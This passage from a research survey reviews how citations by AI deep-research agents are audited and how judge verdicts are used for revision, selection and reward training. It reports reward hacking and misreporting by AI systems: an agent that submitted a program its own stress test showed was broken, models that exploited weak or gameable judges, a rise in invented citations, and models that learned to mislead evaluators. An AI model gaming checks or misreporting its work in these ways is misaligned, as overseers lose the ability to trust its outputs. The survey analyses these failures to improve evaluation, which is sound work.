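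The report has four citations. Two of them lead to a source that supports the statement (statement 1 with A, and statement 2 with B), so citation accuracy is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. No source supports statement 3, so the share of unsupported statements is 1 ÷ 3 = 33%. These are all eight measurements:

| Measurement | Meaning | Heat pump report |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | An answer to a debate question gives arguments for only one side | Not a debate question |
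| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and gets the highest score for confident wording | Not a debate question |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question | 3 of 3 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 3 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 3 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to cover every supported statement | 1 of 3 (B alone) |
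| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 4 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links that the report cites | 2 of 3 |

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 were research questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Three of the systems were the ordinary search modes of You.com, Bing and Perplexity, with citation accuracy between 40% and 68%. These are the results for the other six:

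| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | Relevant statements | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 13.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 22.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 12.4% | 80.1% |
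| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 41.1% | 69.7% |

The paper's summary gives the citation accuracy of deep research modes as 40% to 80%. The lower end comes from the text, which lists Gemini at 40.3%, but the table lists it at 50.3%.

When asked opposite versions of the same debate question, GPT-5 deep research sided with the view in the question each time. One-sided answers like these are a form of cherry-picking that citation probes miss.

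### How far to trust the DeepTRACE figures

Two people checked 100 of the judge's support verdicts, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's. If the judge and the humans both gave yes-or-no verdicts, half of the claim-source pairs were supported, and the judge made both kinds of error equally often, then it was wrong about 19% of the time. Such a judge would give an agent with perfect citations a citation accuracy of 81%, about what GPT-5 deep research scored. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have raised the scores of GPT-5's own reports.

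The figures for unsupported statements are harder to believe. Perplexity's deep research reports averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations, and 3 or 4 of those citations were accurate. But the table's other averages imply that any source supported only about one relevant statement per six reports. For both to be true, most of the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, a class meant for greetings, introductions and the like. It seems more likely that the relevance step was faulty than that the agent supported almost none of its statements.

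Venkit and colleagues report about 80,000 checks, but comparing every relevant statement with every readable source would take more than a million comparisons for these six systems, judging by their average report lengths. One call to the judge may have covered many comparisons. If the team instead left some sources unchecked, the reported share of unsupported statements is too high. Citation accuracy is less affected because measuring it requires checking only the statement-source pairs that a report cites.

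### "Cited but Not Verified"

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models in their own research agent, so the results describe the models more than any commercial product. The agent writes in Markdown, and a program analyses the document's structure to find citations, which can be numbered references, footnotes or ordinary links. The program also divides the text into sentences, and assigns a citation at the end of a passage to the preceding sentences that have none.

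Each claim-citation pair then goes through three checks. A program tests whether the link opens, and an LLM judge assesses whether the source is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the claim factually, as in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues. The judge counts uncertain cases of support as failures.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
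| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
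| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and finds pages on the right subject therefore still knows little about whether those pages contain the facts. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

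The samples are probably smaller than the 130 research questions that Onweller and colleagues mention, because 130 questions can't produce a success rate of 83.3% or 96.7%. All the rates in the success-rate column fit 30 questions per model. If each model got 30 questions, Pixtral Large's result is based on five reports.

### Why support fell as agents searched more

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that two of the models could make. These are the shares of pairs with factual support:

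| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was about 42 percentage points, which the paper describes as 42%. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22. The share of cited pages that were on topic stayed above 92% throughout.

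Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, which would be a real fault in the agent. After reading a hundred pages, a model may state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page, or merge figures from two pages into one claim.

The reports may also have changed. An agent can write little after two tool calls beyond the main facts on the pages it has opened, but after 150 it may include more figures, comparisons and disputed points, which are harder to cite correctly. The agent could then score lower on the longer investigation even if it was equally careful in both.

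Other possible causes lie in the measurement. If an agent writes a four-sentence paragraph with one link at the end, the program pairs each sentence with that link. The linked page may support only the last sentence, so the other three pairs fail, even if the agent never meant the link to cover them. If longer investigations lead to longer paragraphs, the score falls for this reason alone. Sentences that combine facts from several pages can also fail wrongly, as with NIST's faithfulness probe, because the judge compares them with one page at a time.

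GPT-5.4's score declines steeply in the table, but this decline doesn't fit the main test well. In the main test, the leading commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score at any limit above two in the second experiment. The paper doesn't report how many questions or citations each point in the second experiment represents. To separate the explanations, researchers could label the same number of claims from short and long investigations, judge each claim against all its sources together, and attribute any remaining decline to the agent.

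### Following uncited claims back to a source

To cover sentences that have no citation, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, have a language model extract all the claims in a report and sort them into six types:

| Type | Claim | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Checked |
| B | Relies on a source cited elsewhere in the same section | Checked |
| C | Relies on a source cited in an earlier section | Checked |
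| D | Repeats or organises earlier content | Not checked |
| E | Needs no citation | Not checked |
| F | Has no identifiable source | Counted but not checked |

For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on and borrows their citations:

sources to check for a sentence = its own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it relies on

For example, a report might cite source 1 for a company's sales of 40,000 in 2020 and source 2 for its sales of 80,000 in 2024. If the report's conclusion then states without a citation that sales doubled in four years, DEER checks that sentence against both sources.

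DEER also reports evidence coverage, the share of all claims that belong to types A, B and C. An agent that deletes doubtful footnotes to raise its pass rate will usually lower its coverage. But recaps and claims that need no citation also lower coverage, so a low score doesn't always mean that sources are missing.

The wider coverage also introduces more errors. The chosen set-up found 91% of the 728 claims that people had extracted from two reports, but it was much less accurate at sorting them by type (F1 of 67.5 out of 100). For 131 uncited claims that the model had sorted correctly, about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct.

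The support check rejects many supported claims, which its headline accuracy doesn't show. Two people labelled 100 claims and found that 82 had support and 5 did not. The other 13 apparently had sources that they couldn't open. The low-cost judge that Han and colleagues chose was right on 77.0% of these claims, which fits 20 errors among the 87 labelled as supported or unsupported. Accepting all 87 would have been right 94% of the time. Only 5 claims lacked support, so at most 5 of the 20 errors can be false acceptances, and the judge rejected at least 15 of the 82 supported claims, or 18%. It was right on 88.5% of the claims that the team had deliberately falsified. This matches the planted-error tests, where judges caught most bad citations but also rejected many good ones.

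Web search made a large difference in the main test. Models without it scored between 1.1 and 2.3 out of 10 for information integrity, which combines factual support with the quality and variety of sources, while OpenAI's deep research system scored 7.1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher with ordinary web search (7.0) than with a dedicated research mode (6.0).

According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. DEER comes close, because it also classes sources as reliable or unreliable based on their type, such as a journal or a personal blog. But a journal article can be wrong or out of date.

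### Changing pages and judge error

These audits use live web pages, which can change between the agent's visit and the judge's, and some pages can't be read at all. DeepTRACE excluded the sources behind about 15% of links because they led to a paywall, a missing page or another error. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 15 lead to unreadable pages and 60 of the other 85 are supported by their sources. Citation accuracy is 71% if the unreadable pages are excluded and 60% if they count as failures.

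The agents also do not all search the same fixed set of documents. If one agent cites better sources than another, its model may be better, or its search tool may have reached more pages. Running all agents on one frozen collection with the same search tool, as Chaganti did, removes this difference in search access and lets others repeat the test.

Judge error can change the published rates substantially. If the judge in the 14-model test made errors as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, the standard correction would raise Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 76.8% to about 95% and GPT-5 Mini's from 38.9% to about 41%. Onweller and colleagues reviewed between 50 and 100 verdicts to adjust their judge but don't publish its error rates, so the right correction is unknown. The gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but the percentages are weak evidence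 of how many citations are faulty.

Providers have since replaced many of the systems in these tests, and a new version can cite differently. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared two versions of ChatGPT and found that, of the source types it examined, the earlier version cited news pages most often and the later one cited academic pages most often. Auditors also can't tell from a finished report which agent in a team made a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* addresses this problem.

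### Systems from the second half of 2026

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems. They had no commercial stake in the tools, and they used a fixed collection of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of the same articles, so the team knew what the collection contained.

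Three tools read all the articles and built a database with a quotation and page number for each. A program then looked for every quotation in its source. The tools also had to tell articles that discuss the plume in substance from those that only mention it:

| | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that match word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
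| Substantial articles recognised | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 | 34 of 84 | 65 of 84 |

Two of the tools never misquoted an article, but they often misjudged how the article used the term, which a program that only matches quotations can't detect. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found a similarly high rate of exact quotation in medicine for Claude Opus 5, which gave a word-for-word quotation for 97.9% of its 658 clinical claims. The older GPT-4.1-mini did so for 34.4% of 570 claims. These figures don't measure whether the quotations support the claims.

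The tools also wrote literature reviews, and two experts rated them without knowing which tool had written each one. Both experts gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. They also found errors that a citation check could miss. One review described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, although the term originally meant warm, dry air above a moist layer. A probe that used those articles as its knowledge base could accept this mistake. Another review claimed "absolute consensus", although the instructions prohibited claims of consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate.

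In a separate search test, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without a university login and 82 with one, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. An auditor using only the open web could easily have mistaken the effect of access for a difference in ability. But the study covers only one narrow topic, and its two experts disagreed about which tool wrote the best review.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers more systems, with 40 tasks and 360 reports. GPT-6 in ChatGPT Deep Research scored highest on evidence, with 86.1 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 39.6. These scores combine ratings with comparisons between reports, so they aren't percentages of citations that had support. The judging system opens sources only for claims that could affect its judgement.

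The judge's overall preference between two reports matched a human reviewer's in 69 of 80 pairs, but on evidence alone it matched in only 47. Turning off the feedback from source checks left the overall figure at 69. This may mean the checks added little, or that the reviewer's overall preference depended mostly on qualities visible in the text. One member of the project team supplied all the human preferences. Most of the lead researchers work at Meituan, whose system, LongCat, came second overall with 82.6 points, half a point behind ChatGPT. LongCat scored 68.8 on another set of reports that the team used for validation.

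### Checks inside organisations

Companies often want agents to cite internal documents, which are more like NIST's fixed collection than the open web. Onweller and colleagues did not include such agents in their audit, so the rates they report are a poor guide to how those agents perform.

Han and colleagues had 5,842 queries from an internal deep research system at LG. They used the queries to choose DEER's mix of topics, but not as test questions. Most of the users were not experts, and many queries were follow-ups that made sense only within a longer session. The team instead wrote DEER's 50 tasks from difficult exam questions. DEER's scores therefore measure how agents handle expert assignments, and may not reflect how often agents mislead the people who sent those queries.

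*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes checks in a working system for scientific research, though the evidence comes from its developers. They used "audit agents" to detect forbidden internet downloads and keep test data from leaking into the research. In an experiment, they took 50 claims from each of three research systems and falsified 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditors did worse on the records of the two other systems than on those of DiscoveryAgent, which saves intermediate states and the origin of each result. An organisation that wants to audit its agents may therefore need to decide what the agents should record before they start work.

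## Using verdicts to correct or train the agent

After a probe has judged a report, a person can look at the citations it rejected, the agent can revise them, a program can keep the best of several attempts, or a developer can use the verdicts as rewards in training. Judge errors do different damage in each case:

| Use | Effect of a false acceptance | Effect of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for a person | Nobody looks at the bad citation | A person spends time on a sound one |
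| Ask the agent to revise | The error stays in the report | The agent rewrites a sound sentence and may damage it |
| Choose among attempts | A bad attempt can win | The only good attempt can lose |
| Reward during training | The model learns to repeat the error | The model learns to avoid sound work |

Flagging is the safest use because a person makes the decision. A probe can flag every rejection, or only the cases where several judges disagree. In the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, each of the six labelling models agreed with the human reviewer on only 43% to 67% of the disputed questions of factual support, so a person adds a lot in such cases. But flagging only disagreements misses errors that all the judges share, so the person should also read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

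### Asking the agent to revise

In this set-up, the agent receives the judge's reasons and rewrites the rejected sentences, as NIST plans for its own probes. Current research agents plan, search and write in a single pass, according to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), so developers have to add the revision loop themselves. Whether it helps depends on a simple balance:

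net gain = (bad citations flagged × share repaired) − (good citations flagged × share damaged)

Having the agent revise the citations a judge flags can improve a weak report but make a good one slightly worse. Suppose the agent repairs 70% of the bad citations it revises and damages 20% of the good ones. In a report with 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, GPT-5.4-mini would flag about 17 bad and 15 good, given its error rates on the citation benchmark. The agent would then repair 12 and damage 3. In a report with 95 good citations and 5 bad ones, it would repair 3 and damage 3 or 4.

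Revising a report after feedback can do a lot of damage. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five research agents feedback on reports they had written. When the feedback asked for one missing point, the agents added it in 90% to 94% of cases, but 24% to 39% of the points the reports had already covered scored lower afterwards. For OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, the share of cited claims that had support also fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the dataset. When the only feedback was to reflect on the report and revise it, that share fell by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Better prompts and a separate revision agent didn't solve these problems.

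Random variation in the judge's verdicts may explain some of the lower coverage scores. The feedback also included requests for new content, and adding content may disrupt more of the report than correcting a single citation. A program could limit the damage by letting the agent change only the flagged sentences, although correcting a figure may also require changes to the conclusion.

### Tracing a mistake to one agent

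When several agents produce a report together, feedback should go to the one that made the mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a way to find it. The method starts with a sentence in the final report that lacks the citations it needs, then uses GPT-5 mini to compare the sentence with the material its writer received:

1. If the material doesn't fully support the sentence, the writer hallucinated.
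2. If the support depends on material without citations, the writer relied on uncited input.
3. If the material has citations but the sentence has none, the writer dropped them.
4. If the sentence has some of the necessary citations but not all, its citations are insufficient.

If the sentence passes all four tests, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting material and repeats the tests. It stops when it finds a mistake or reaches an original source.

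The researchers applied this method to three open-source systems, using 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, it traced 84.7% of the final report's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher agents. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors and the agent that writes the chapters for the rest. Some citations in the final report pointed to internal notes instead of sources. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, all the errors began at the orchestrator and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

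AI-Q's researcher agents looked much worse when the team tested them separately. They made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. The difference is partly because many of their notes never reach the report, and partly because the method works backwards and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

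The team then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions:

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Orchestrator reads source excerpts instead of researchers' notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Orchestrator is told not to use uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources, and neither noticeably reduced quality. But the standard errors for recall are between 3 and 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be partly chance. After the second change, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher agents' share rose to 23.0%. The researcher agents didn't necessarily get worse, because fixing the orchestrator's mistakes can expose earlier mistakes that the method had missed.

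The method agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. That is reliable enough to show which part of a system needs work, but not to correct individual sentences without another check.

### From claims to a certificate

A revision loop needs specific, well-founded objections. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier that produces them by testing the agent's work against a list of conditions. It works in four stages:

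1. **Claims.** A language model turns the agent's record and answer into a graph of claims, which shows which claims depend on which others. It does this before any checks run, so the results can't influence the choice of claims.
2. **Obligations.** A second model lists the conditions that each claim has to meet. For the final result, it sees the task and basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's account, so the agent can't substitute an easier goal. A critic model then looks for a wrong result that would meet every condition, or a correct one that wouldn't.
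3. **Checks.** One model proposes a test for each condition, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the test settled the question.
4. **Certificate.** Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict of verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. The certificate contains the claims, conditions and evidence behind it.

Suppose an agent has to find the largest file and save its name in result.txt. Even if the agent's record shows that it found the right name, that isn't enough for a pass. A check has to find the largest file independently and open result.txt. A check that crashes or can't run is never counted as a pass in the certificate.

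The certificate is a record that others can inspect and repeat. It is not a proof because, although the code applies the rules strictly, language models still determine the conditions and how to test them.

### Choosing among several attempts

If an agent attempts a task several times, a program can keep an attempt that the verifier accepts. In the notation of the earlier correction formula, with t now the share of attempts that are good, the chance that an accepted attempt is good is:

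t(1 − r) ÷ [t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a]

If a verifier rejects 20% of good attempts and accepts 10% of bad ones, the chance that an accepted attempt is good is 97% when 80% of attempts are good, but only 30% when 5% are. Making more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, but it doesn't improve that 30%. Halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 46%, while halving the false rejection rate would raise it only to 32%. A verifier used to select attempts on hard tasks should therefore be strict.

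Sun and colleagues tested selection on 445 recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on 3, so selection mattered only for the other 36. The comparison system, LLM-as-a-Verifier, scores the record of each attempt without inspecting the resulting files.

| Selector | Correct choices, 36 tasks | Correct choices, all 89 tasks |
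|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same model | 24 | 74 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published set-up | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 30 | 80 |
| Best possible | 36 | 86 |

The paper reports a gain of six tasks over "the strongest baseline", but the gain over the best published set-up is only about two. The scoring may also favour Agent-as-a-Verifier, because a choice counts as correct if any of the attempts tied for first place succeeded. A system with five possible verdicts can easily produce ties, and a user who had to pick one of the tied attempts might pick a bad one.

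Its six misses show what is hard about this approach. In two, it accepted a failed attempt because it had compared the result with data the agent itself had produced. In another two, it rejected the only successful attempt by reading the task too literally. For instance, it failed a video-processing program for importing a standard Python module that the task didn't name. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. A stronger model corrected some mistakes in a follow-up test but still accepted a circular check and rejected the video program.

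### Checking while the agent works

Sun and colleagues also connected the verifier to a working agent. The agent submitted claims as it went and received any counterexamples before it finished. Each benchmark's own test, not the verifier, decided whether the agent had succeeded:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
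| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark | 50 | 37 | 45 |

In total, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to detect. The verifier showed analytically that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

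The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, and an agent with the same extra time but no verifier might have improved too. This objection applies less to the CyberGym result because both versions had a two-hour limit per task. Each version attempted each task only once.

### When the official test missed a broken condition

One Terminal-Bench task shows why even an official coded test may need checking. The agent had to write a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and its eigenvector v. The task instructions required A × v to equal λ × v within a small tolerance.

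For a two-by-two matrix A with a and b in its top row, the agent's program used the vector v = [b, λ − a]. This is correct in exact arithmetic whenever b isn't zero. But in a matrix where a is about −5.4 × 10²³, λ and a can be so close that the computer stores them as the same number. The program then calculates λ − a as zero and returns the wrong vector. In the verifier's counterexample, the second entry of A × v was 0.53, while the second entry of λ × v was 0.

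The official test gave this program full marks. The official test's two correctness checks used the same single random matrix for each size, and its speed check never verified the answers. Agent-as-a-Verifier found the counterexample after trying 4,083 matrices, and anyone can rerun it.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without achieving what the test is supposed to measure. The agent's own stress test had revealed a similar failure, but the agent submitted the program anyway, which could also have been carelessness. The verifier was right to reject the program because it broke the printed condition, even though few users would need such an extreme matrix.

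### Verdicts as rewards

In the common training method GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies this to a deep research agent. An LLM judge gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none, and also checks whether the cited text is relevant. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. A program checks that the citation labels refer to real retrieved passages.

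Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, roughly in proportion to Youden's J. In one experiment, a model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. When researchers made a checker accept any answer with a certain feature, the model learned to produce that feature and its real success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

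False rejections can also change a model's behaviour. Leung and colleagues warn that strict citation judges may teach models to hedge too much or cite too little, although they didn't test this. For example, a judge might reject "costs fell by a third" because the source gives only the two prices, but accept "costs changed". Repeated rewards would favour the vaguer sentence. If the judge ignores uncited claims, the model can also avoid the penalty by leaving out the citation. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

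A lenient reward can instead encourage too many citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Across 900 questions, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. An evaluator that looked only at surface features preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following instructions to cite sources.

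Some developers penalise excessive citation. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the judge deducts points for irrelevant citations, so that an agent can't gain by citing every document it retrieved. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) sets a fixed limit of 3.5 citations per source.

### Training against a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's improvement was real. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no role in training, checked answers against the same criteria.

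Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers also looked at criteria that an answer had just begun to pass:

exploitation rate = newly passed criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ all newly passed criteria

(The calculation gives more weight to more important criteria.)

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
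|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An ordinary accuracy test would have understated this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed only about 10% of all medical criteria before training. Training rewarded whatever the judge accepted, including its mistakes, so errors made up a larger share of the new passes.

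HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the specific one. A citation judge can fail in the same way when it accepts a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact.

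A stronger judge couldn't fix flaws in the criteria. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. If NIST's completeness rubric were the only reward, it could have a similar effect, because an agent could satisfy it by adding every caveat it finds.

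The panel consists of language models, so it may share some of the training judges' mistakes. The researchers also trained each version only once. The evidence about research agents is indirect too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Why the guiding probe can't be the measure

A probe's pass rate can rise even if the report doesn't improve. Suppose 80 of 100 citations are good, and a judge wrongly rejects 20% of good citations and accepts 10% of bad ones. The initial pass rate is 66%. The agent then rewords each rejected sentence up to four times without making any citation better or worse, and the judge errs independently on each new wording. Nearly all the good citations end up passing, as do 41% of the bad ones. The pass rate rises to 88%, although still only 80% of the citations are good.

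The statistical correction no longer works either. It gives the correct 80% for the first pass rate but 112% for the second, because the agent kept only the wordings that passed, which changed the judge's error rates. Training can distort the result further, since a model can learn which wordings pass instead of finding them by chance. Text that the agent writes or finds in a source can also sway a judge.

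Developers can use a different judge for the final measurement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family. It also leaves out random criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit a fixed list. A separate judge can expose large problems, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes, and another in which a model's answers also fooled the judge reserved for evaluation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge before training to study such failures.

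The best check on both judges is to have people label a random sample of the finished agent's final reports. Labels from before revision or training no longer show how often the judge is wrong. The reviewers also need to open the sources, because a quick reading for plausibility isn't enough. Naboulsi cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators.

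Coded checks are useful because good writing can't influence them. But an agent can learn to satisfy a narrow rule, for instance by adding exact quotations that don't support its claims. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited weaknesses in coded tests of tool use at rates from 0% to 22.3%. So coded checks can guard against particular faults, but they can't replace human review of whether the sources support the claims.

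The final test questions also have to be separate from those used to choose the best version. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trained a small model to find the right paper to cite, chose its best version by comparing 22 noisy evaluations on 60 validation questions, then based its performance claims on a test set not used in that choice. The winning validation score can be much higher than the model's true accuracy. If 22 equally good models with a true accuracy of 50% each answered a different set of 60 questions, the best would score about 62% on average by luck alone. An organisation that keeps adjusting its agent after each test will likewise need new questions for its final measurement.
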